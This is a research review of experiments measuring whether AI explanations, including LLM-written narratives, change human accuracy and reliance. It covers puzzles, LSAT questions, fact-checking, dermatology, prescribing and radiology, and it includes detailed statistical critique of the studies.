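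The evidence that extra time leads to better decisions is mixed. Among the 2020 participants who judged incomes, each additional second per decision was associated with about one percentage point higher accuracy. But careful people may be both slower and more accurate, so slowing someone down would not necessarily improve their answers. There was no such relationship among those who predicted reoffending. In the drop-out experiment, final decisions that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds, probably because people spend longer on hard cases.

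Shorter explanations can save time. In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) had 44 people use a simulated smartwatch on which an LLM recommended actions, such as opening an app. Some explanations were in full sentences. Others reduced the reasons to four items with icons: what the person was doing, with which object, where, and for what purpose. People acted faster with the short version and found it less demanding to read, but they were less satisfied with it because they missed the detail.

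## Laboratory results on other tasks

Puzzles, logic questions and factual claims differ from predictions about students or incomes because a reader can in principle work out or look up the answer. In experiments on such tasks, adding reasons to an AI's prediction has raised accuracy by anywhere from zero to 24 percentage points.

### The record before LLM narratives

By 2020, several research teams had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its predictions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was usually far more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time and the AI 87.0%. People who saw the AI's predictions and explanations were right 74.6% of the time, so letting the AI decide alone would have been more accurate.

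Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. For the reviews, highlights marked the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer. For the LSAT, the researchers found no software that could write reasonable explanations, so one of them condensed explanations from a preparation book to at most two sentences each. The book explained only the correct options, so the researchers also wrote a supporting argument for each wrong one. The comparison group saw a confidence score as well as the AI's prediction.

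Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, later collected the average scores:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Prediction and confidence | The same, with reasons for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 84% | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Book reviews | 84% | 87.5% | 90.5% | 92% |
| LSAT questions | 65% | 58% | 69.5% | 68.5% |

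On every task, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results further. Explanations generally made people more accurate when the AI was right. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, they made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On book reviews, people given explanations scored about five points higher even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books unaided, and so learned to rely on it less.

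The study also tested an adaptive display, which showed an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI had low confidence in its first. People then agreed less often with the low-confidence predictions, but they were not significantly more accurate.

Schemmer and colleagues pooled results from nine articles. Eleven comparisons, with 999 participants in total, tested an AI with explanations against the same AI without them. The average difference was 0.07 standard deviations in favour of explanations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.30). Individual scores in these experiments mostly had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 percentage points, so 0.07 amounts to less than one percentage point. Results varied enough that a new experiment could plausibly find a substantial benefit or harm. People with an AI and explanations did much better than people with no AI (0.59 standard deviations),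 but most or all of that gain could come from the predictions. The eleven comparisons exclude Bansal and colleagues' data because Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, which left those experiments without a group that saw only predictions.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a newer meta-analysis that combined 27 articles, three times as many as the earlier one. In its comparison of AI with and without explanations, which included 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.16). This is statistically significant but still about one point. The benefit also varied with study quality. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for instance because the researchers did not say how they assigned people to groups. In studies with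 a low risk, it was 0.05 and not significant.

Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals, and suggested that what matters is how well an explanation's form fits the task. The comparison did not include free prose written by an LLM.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people working with an AI against whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On average the combination did significantly worse, and whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. A summary by MIT Sloan, Malone's business school, adds that combinations were most promising where people outperform the AI and in creating content. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*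 (2025) responds to this meta-analysis by calling for experiments that give people a chance to learn, since people who don't learn how an AI behaves cannot adapt to it.

These averages are a reasonable first estimate of the effects of LLM narratives, but they are weak evidence because most of the pooled explanations were highlights, rules, scores or examples. Few of the experiments could have used a modern LLM.

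### Visual puzzles

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested LLM explanations on two kinds of reasoning task. The first was a visual puzzle in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options.

In the first of three studies, 27 people solved up to 16 puzzles each and earned more for right answers. They answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either prose by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the image most affected a neural network's answer. Participants read on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

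| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence did not rise until they saw the explanation (p = 0.010), which did not improve their accuracy further (p = 0.960). No group saw a puzzle a third time without an explanation, so part of the rise in confidence could come from seeing the puzzle again, although this is less likely because confidence did not rise at the second viewing. The results also combine prose and heatmaps, so they do not isolate the effect of narratives. People who have answered the same puzzle twice may also be reluctant to change their minds again, whatever the explanation.

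People made limited use of the AI even before they saw its reasons. They adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was lowest and only 35.9% when it was highest. Their accuracy therefore stayed far below the 76% advertised for the AI.

The second study avoided the repeated answers by dividing 100 people into five groups of 20. Each person solved ten hard puzzles. For the four groups with AI, the researchers selected puzzles so that the AI was right on exactly six of the ten. People without AI scored 24.6%. Those with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and it made no significant difference whether they saw the prediction alone or also saw an LLM explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option.

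The groups had similar accuracy but may have used the AI's predictions differently. People with LLM explanations followed 84.2% of the correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. People who saw probabilities followed 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, these rates give accuracies of 57.0% and 60.5%. The differences in error recovery across the four groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), so they are only weak evidence that the AI's errors were harder to notice with prose explanations than with probabilities.

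The study does not isolate the effect of the narrative, because the groups also differed in which model made their predictions. Claude made the predictions and wrote the explanations for one group, the neural network made the predictions for the heatmap and probability groups, and the group that saw only predictions got half from each. The researchers selected puzzles to suit each model's record, so the groups may also have faced puzzles of different difficulty.

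A simple rule would have done better than any group. It accepts the neural network's answer if its top probability exceeds the next by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. Applied to the answers of the people who saw probabilities, the rule was right 69.5% of the time. People evidently used only part of the information the probabilities gave them about when to trust the network.

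### Logic questions

In the third study, 80 people each received ten LSAT questions, again in groups of 20 and with an AI that was right on six. ChatGPT-5 supplied the predictions, the LLM explanations and the probabilities. Another group read explanations that Bansal and colleagues had prepared for their 2021 experiment.

| What people saw | Correct predictions followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
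|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Prediction and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The group with LLM explanations was significantly more accurate than each of the others, and the only one to beat the AI's 60%. The accuracy identity, A = p·c + (1 − p)·e, shows where the gain came from:

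- With the LLM explanation: 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 53.5% + 19.0% = 72.5%
- With the prediction alone: 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 37.5% + 11.0% = 48.5%

Sixteen points of the 24-point gain came from people following more of ChatGPT-5's correct predictions, and the other eight came from people correcting more of its wrong ones. The increase in corrections suggests that readers learned something about the questions, because a greater willingness to agree with ChatGPT-5 would, on its own, have led them to correct fewer errors.

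The overall gain of 24 points is too large to attribute to chance differences between the groups. Each group gave 200 answers, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. It is less certain how far the gain generalises, because each person saw only four wrong predictions, and each one counts for 25 points of error recovery. If everyone in a group answered the same ten questions, a single explanation with an obvious flaw could account for the whole 20-point rise in error recovery.

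The published statistics for error recovery also appear to contain a mistake. Cohen and colleagues report the same Kruskal–Wallis result, H = 22.30, for group differences in recovery and in accuracy. (The test compares groups by ranking everyone's scores.) Two different measures would very rarely give exactly the same result. A rough calculation suggests that 22.30 belongs to accuracy. For recovery to produce it, people in the same group would need to have had almost identical scores, but chance alone should spread scores on four questions by around 20 points. The true figure for recovery is probably much lower and may or may not be statistically significant.

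The researchers set the AI's accuracy at 60%, and this choice affects how impressive the result looks. If people followed and corrected predictions at the same rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, explanations would raise their accuracy from 59% to 85%. That gain is larger than the one at 60%, but people would reach 90% by accepting every answer. At these rates, people with explanations are more accurate than the AI only if it is right less than about 81% of the time.

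In the first version of their article, "The Persuasion Paradox", Cohen and colleagues concluded that narratives can increase confidence and reliance without improving performance, and can sometimes undermine it. That described the first puzzle study fairly well, but it was an odd summary of research that included a 24-point gain. In the revised version, they claim only that no single form of support works best on every task, which fits their results better.

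### Checking facts and naming dogs

Fact-checking experiments test whether people can use prose to judge a claim that they could also look up. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players wrote statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. Some participants saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. Others saw a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from the same paragraphs.

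People with no help were right 59% of the time, compared with 73% for those given the paragraphs and 74% for those given the explanation. People were faster with the explanation, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 with the paragraphs. They must have skimmed the paragraphs, since reading all ten, at an average of 188 words each, would take nearly eight minutes.

No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict could account for the entire 15-point gain among people who saw explanations. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, and people would have done slightly better by always following its verdict.

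The difference between the explanation and the paragraphs is larger when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT was right. Because each claim was either true or false, discernment can also be calculated from these figures, even for groups that never saw ChatGPT's verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
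| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 33 points |

The group with only the explanation followed ChatGPT's wrong verdicts 65% of the time. Many said the text looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. When people caught an error, they most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, New York.

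Showing readers arguments for both sides reduced their over-reliance on ChatGPT, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT had been right. They had to choose between two arguments, and ChatGPT could invent support for the false one. For a claim that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins, ChatGPT wrote one argument that put the manager third and another that correctly put the manager fifth. Readers who did not already know the answer had little basis for choosing between them.

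Si and colleagues conclude that adding explanations to the paragraphs brought no benefit. Going by their figures, however, people given both were right about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for those given only the paragraphs. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real.

In *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) asked people to identify dog breeds in photographs. Participants saw an AI's label for each photograph and a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the label. For some photographs, they also read a narrative written by GPT-4o. The narratives did not improve overall accuracy. They made participants more confident, especially when the label was correct, but also more likely to accept wrong labels. These results show the effect of adding a narrative to a label and heatmap, not to a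 label alone.

### Does verifiability explain the pattern?

Several of these results fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when readers can use them to check the answer. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each stated reason with the text. People who saw Wikipedia paragraphs with evidence about a claim were better at telling ChatGPT's right verdicts from its wrong ones than people who saw only its explanation. Few lay people can confirm that a certain ear shape belongs to one breed of terrier, and on that task people accepted more errors when they saw the narratives.

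The puzzle results are harder to explain, because anyone can check a claim such as "the number of shapes grows by one across each row" by looking at the panels and counting. In the first version of their article, Cohen and colleagues suggested that readers of a puzzle explanation have difficulty because they must turn a sequence of sentences into a spatial pattern and keep it in mind, while readers of an LSAT explanation can stay with words throughout. Haag's idea of fit between task and format is similar. Both are compatible with Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people check an answer when checking takes much less effort than solving the problem. On this account, people could have checked the puzzle explanations, but doing so took too much effort.

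That account is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. The puzzle and LSAT studies used different LLMs, and their tasks differed in difficulty and number of options, not only in whether they were visual or verbal. With so few experiments, it is easy to find an explanation that fits the results after they are known.

Checking also depends on the reader's own knowledge and intuitions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while they judged incomes and guessed people's professions from short biographies. Participants overrode the AI because they already had a strong view of the answer, thought the explanation gave weight to the wrong inputs, or had a sense of where such a model would be unreliable. Showing people scores for each input did not improve their decisions and increased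 over-reliance. Showing them two similar cases, with the AI's predictions and the true answers, reduced over-reliance and helped them do better than either they or the AI did alone.

This last result suggests that verifiability isn't a complete explanation. Seeing that the AI misjudged a similar person's income doesn't verify its answer about this person, but it gives a reason to doubt that answer, which Guo, Ustun and Hullman argued an explanation could do. The evidence is preliminary because the sample was small and most participants had often used machine learning or considered themselves experts in it.

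### The same kind of question in 2021 and 2026

LSAT explanations failed in one experiment and succeeded in another. The verifiability of the task cannot account for this difference, but comparing the two experiments narrows down the other possible causes.

| | Bansal and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 65% | 60% |
| People per group | About 100 | 20 |
| Questions each | 20 | 10 |
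| Source of the explanation | Researchers, from a preparation book | ChatGPT-5 |
| Accuracy without explanation | 69.5% (with confidence score) | 48.5% |
| Accuracy with explanation | 68.5% | 72.5% |

People with explanations did about equally well in both studies. The results differed mainly in the groups without explanations, which scored 21 points apart. Much of the gain in 2026 therefore reflects how badly people did with the prediction alone. They rejected more than a third of ChatGPT-5's correct answers and scored lower than Bansal and colleagues' participants had with no AI.

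The questions may have been harder in 2026, or the participants may have been less skilled or less willing to trust the AI. Cohen and colleagues had no unaided group on the LSAT, so their data can't distinguish these possibilities. In 2021, participants had to pass two screening questions, earned 30 cents for each right answer and learned after each question whether they had been right. These conditions should encourage careful use of a bare prediction. The confidence scores are a less likely cause of the gap, because probabilities did not help in 2026. ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not that answer was right.

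However, a weak comparison group cannot fully explain the result. In the 2026 study, people who read expert explanations came from the same pool and saw AI predictions of the same accuracy, but scored 17 points lower than those who read ChatGPT-5's explanations, so something about the text itself must have helped.

One possible reason that error recovery rose along with agreement is that the ChatGPT-5 explanations covered all four options. Cohen and colleagues told the model to write one or two sentences on each option, describing what it said and how it related to the argument, whereas a typical narrative explanation argues for the AI's answer. A reader who doubted that answer therefore had material for choosing another. The expert texts argued for an option even when it was wrong, so they gave readers less help in spotting a wrong prediction.

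Bansal and colleagues' data do not support this idea. People who saw reasons for the AI's top two answers scored 68.0%, about the same as those who saw reasons for one. But they saw reasons for only two options, not four, and the researchers had written each argument to support its option rather than assess it. ChatGPT-5 may also have analysed the questions better than a two-sentence summary could. Its texts differed from the expert ones in author, coverage and purpose, so it is unclear which of these contributed to the 17-point difference.

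## Experiments with physicians, medical students and lay people

Medicine is a useful field for testing whether narratives affect experts and novices differently, because researchers can put the same case to a specialist, a student or someone with no training. Four research teams published results between 2024 and 2026 that appear to disagree. Three found that text made at least some readers more likely to follow the AI's mistakes. The fourth found that radiologists diagnosed more cases correctly when an LLM set out its reasoning step by step.

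### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the research on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

In the experiment with lay people, 623 participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without the AI, which was right on 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the prediction, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a text by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. A separate image classifier made the predictions, so GPT-4V's text justified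 predictions that it had not made.

| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

These figures are percentage points of accuracy, although the article gives them as percentages. The 7.7 comes from a regression coefficient of 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of the other two figures in that row, weighted by 10 right and 2 wrong predictions, is also about 7.7.

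All these figures include the effect of the prediction, so the effect of the text is the difference between the last row and the first. LLM text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong, so discernment fell by 1.7 points. Overall accuracy was still 2.9 points higher, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. With the same gain and loss, the text would lower overall accuracy only if the AI were right in fewer than about 58% of cases. Xu and colleagues found that the extra loss on wrong predictions was significant (p = 0.035), but final accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays.

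Lay people also seemed to follow the text regardless of its quality. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, people did 11.7 points better with poor text than with poor heat maps, and 9.2 points better than with poorly chosen photographs.

When the prediction was wrong, GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often applied a real medical criterion to a feature that was ambiguous or only partly present. The classifier called one harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V justified this by writing that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A lay person can confirm the asymmetry in the photograph without knowing how much asymmetry is normal. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone.

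### Physicians diagnosing harder cases

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed as many as three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, which could show any of 34 conditions. The AI that helped them was right about 79% of the time. Without its help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time.

The AI's prediction alone raised this figure by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with LLM text raised it by 17.7. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for the published article. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report, that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. They did on average, but the difference of 8.1 points was not significant (p = 0.268), and its 95% confidence interval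 runs from a loss of 20.7 points with the text to a gain of 4.4. The text may therefore have lowered performance substantially, raised it slightly or had no effect.

Wrong predictions changed physicians' accuracy by no more than about two points, whatever the explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. But accuracy can reveal over-reliance only on cases that physicians would otherwise have got right, and they were right on only 11.5% of cases. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis has followed the AI without any change in accuracy.

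The physicians' larger problem was that they used the AI too little. With its help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, compared with 79% if they had copied its answers. Their three diagnoses included the correct one about 60% of the time, so they often listed the AI's suggestion but did not put it first.

LLM text appeared to improve physicians' calibration. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018). When the AI's prediction was wrong, the other displays weakened this relationship, but LLM text did not. However, the main comparison is between LLM text and no AI, rather than between LLM text and the prediction alone. The p-value reported for the 0.49 correlation also fits a sample of only about 26 people. If each physician contributed one data point, the correlation shows whether more confident physicians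 were more accurate, not whether each physician knew which of their own answers to doubt.

### Medical students choosing a medicine

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, isolated the effect of explanatory text by randomly assigning people to see GPT-4o's advice with or without an explanation. The participants were 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each read 15 written cases and chose between five medicines, making 3,855 decisions in total. The students divided 100 percentage points among the five medicines before and after seeing the advice, and earned more money when they put more points on the right one. "Accuracy" here means the average probability that students assigned to the right medicine.

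| GPT-4o's advice | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (73% of decisions) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| Wrong (27% of decisions) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The net effect is

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 4.6 − 1.3 = +3.3 points

Khanna and colleagues call this pattern a "paradox" and stress the harm, but explanations raised students' average accuracy from about 68% to about 71%, still below GPT-4o's 73.4%. If the gains when the AI was right and the losses when it was wrong stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than 44% of the time.

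When a student's first choice was wrong and GPT-4o was right, explanations raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. When the student's first choice was right and GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%. In both cases, they moved students towards GPT-4o's answer by about 14 percentage points. The net effect was positive because GPT-4o was better at the task than the students, who had averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions beforehand.

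Explanations also made students more certain of their answers, measured by how heavily they concentrated their points on one option. Certainty rose by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale when GPT-4o was right and by 4.6 when it was wrong.

Half of each group saw a single recommendation, and the other half saw GPT-4o's top two options with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing probabilities makes explanations more harmful, because when the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in that format and by 3.1 with a single recommendation. But the 3.5-point difference is only about half its margin of error. Students who saw probabilities also started from a higher level. Without explanations, they put 18.2% on the right medicine when GPT-4o was wrong, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation. Explanations reduced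 both figures by about a third, and students who saw probabilities remained more accurate on wrong advice.

The sample explanation in the format with probabilities discusses a statin and a fibrate for a man with high blood fats, then argues for the statin. Error recovery fell in this format too, so discussing one alternative was not enough to help students catch mistakes. Error recovery rose in the LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where ChatGPT-5's explanations assessed every option.

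The size of these effects is less certain than the tables suggest. Khanna, Wang and colleagues' *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the article with the same 3,855 decisions, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. It gives the net effect as 3.2 points, but those two figures imply only 1.9. The direction is the same in both versions.

### Right and wrong reasons for chest X-rays

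An explanation can contain errors when the prediction is right, or accurate observations when the prediction is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) examined the correctness of explanations and predictions separately, with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. An AI suggested one finding for each X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

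Each participant judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the prediction alone, with a heat map, with text, and with both. The text came from a model trained on radiologists' reports, so it described the location, size and severity of the purported evidence. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, and the researchers split the explanations into two groups at the median rating.

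| | Less correct explanation | More correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | "Revealing": its errors can expose the mistake | "Misleading": true details support a false answer |
| Right prediction | "Confusing": its errors cast doubt on a true answer | "Convincing": true details support a true answer |

A misleading explanation might correctly describe a shadow on the lung and then attribute it to the wrong disease.

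Over all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Compared with showing the prediction alone, the clearest difference was that misleading text made people 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong prediction.

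The correctness of the explanation mattered more for heat maps than for text. Heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when only the heat map or only the prediction was correct (the confusing and misleading cases). In the revealing and convincing cases, text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over the prediction alone, but text alone did not improve it. When the prediction was right and the explanation was poor, people were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heat map, because they accepted the poor text. Xu and colleagues found the same among lay people looking at moles.

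Participants nevertheless ranked the AI that wrote text highest on average and thought that the one with heat maps was 17% less accurate, although the same classifier made every prediction. They spent 42.8 seconds per X-ray with text, compared with 36.0 with the prediction alone.

### Radiologists reading step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for narratives in medicine, from an experiment with 101 American radiologists who had an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. For each patient, they read a short description, looked at one or two scans and typed an answer. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a standard answer, a list of five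 possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| What radiologists saw | People | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the standard answer (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.040), or about one and a half more correct diagnoses out of 20. They were also 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list (p = 0.004).

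When GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed more than 90% of its right diagnoses and only 30% of its wrong ones. When it gave a list of diagnoses, they followed the first one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. They suggest that a list can seem complete and discourage physicians from considering other diagnoses.

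The comparison with the standard answer only partly supports this conclusion. Radiologists who saw the standard answer followed 25% to 31% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, about the same as those who saw the reasoning. The groups differed on right diagnoses with a flawed explanation, which radiologists followed 81% of the time with the standard answer and 94% with the reasoning. This is still better than the result among lay people and medical students, for whom text increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions. But it does not show that the reasoning helped radiologists notice mistakes, and their following more of the right diagnoses with flawed explanations does not suggest that they checked the explanations closely.

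GPT-4's own accuracy also differed between the groups, because asking it to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 right instead of 15. Since radiologists followed about nine in ten of its right diagnoses, one extra right diagnosis could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three forms or wrong in all three, radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the standard answer, which was not a significant difference. They point out that this check leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference. It also leaves less data, so it could have missed a real effect. In a regression that used every case and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists were still more accurate with the reasoning (p = 0.016).

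The same check casts doubt on the explanation for the list's failure. On the consistent cases, radiologists with the list were right 95.8% of the time, slightly more often than those with the reasoning. The list's first diagnosis was wrong on seven of the 20 cases, and on three of those the correct diagnosis was second. Radiologists often chose the first diagnosis anyway. A better model might therefore make the list as useful as the reasoning.

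The standard answer averaged 63 words and often included reasons as well as a prediction. In the published example, about a woman with a mass behind a blind eye, it is three paragraphs long and uses the scans to support a diagnosis of cancer that probably began in the eye. The 7.2 points therefore measure the advantage of a 189-word explanation over a short one. The longer text in that example opens with the diagnosis, so it is a post-hoc explanation, although Spitzer and colleagues call the format "chain-of-thought".

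A hospital that asks an LLM to reason step by step gets both the longer text and any improvement in the diagnosis, so their combined effect may matter more for medical practice than the effect of the prose alone. Even so, every group of radiologists was less accurate than GPT-4 alone.

### How much do the results conflict?

The studies' findings seem more different than they are because the studies emphasise different outcomes. Khanna and colleagues lead with the harm from wrong advice, and Spitzer and colleagues lead with overall accuracy. The table compares the effect of text on overall accuracy.

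| Study | Readers | Text | AI accuracy | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Lay people | Argument for another model's prediction | 83% | +2.9 points (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Argument for another model's prediction | 79% | −8.1 points (not significant) |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | GPT-4o's reasons for its advice | 73% | +3.3 points |
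| Kayser and colleagues | Doctors and medical students | Findings in the style of a radiology report | 70% | No significant difference |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Long reasoning instead of a short answer | 80% against 75% | +7.2 points |

Given their margins of error, all four numbers in the last column are compatible with a true gain of about three points in every study, so much of the apparent conflict over accuracy could be chance. A small gain would also make sense if text mainly makes people follow the AI, since the AI was better than the lay people, the primary care physicians, the medical students and the radiologists.

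The results for wrong predictions are harder to reconcile. Text explanations made lay people and medical students less accurate when the AI was wrong. The doctors and students reading X-rays were more likely to accept a wrong finding when the text contained true details. However, longer reasoning did not noticeably increase radiologists' reliance on wrong diagnoses. Expertise could explain this difference, but so could the kind of text, the cases and the comparison group.

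### Does expertise protect people?

Xu, the lead author of the dermatology study, told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence that convinces them. Zewe reports the same idea. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and uses the text to check it, while a lay person uses the text to form an opinion.

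Comparing lay people with physicians cannot test this, because their tasks differed. Lay people chose between two answers and were right 70% of the time without help, while physicians chose from a long list and were nearly always wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A participant counted as "deferential" if they got some cases right when the AI was right and none when it was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037).

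This is better evidence, but the measure does not separate deferring to the AI from not knowing the diagnosis. The AI was wrong on only two or three of each person's cases. A physician who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of missing all of those cases, and so could be classed as deferential. Students may have been classed as deferential more often because they knew less dermatology, rather than because they were more willing to follow the AI. Even among physicians, those who read LLM text before making their own diagnosis were more likely to be deferential.

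Other studies with specialists and novices fit the idea that expertise helps. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with an AI's predictions and 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). Thirty-four of them improved and 20 got worse. In an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations that combined text with marked regions of the image raised dermatologists' confidence and trust compared with AI alone. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 novice medical students in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations made the students significantly less accurate, and correct ones did not significantly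 improve their accuracy compared with no explanation.

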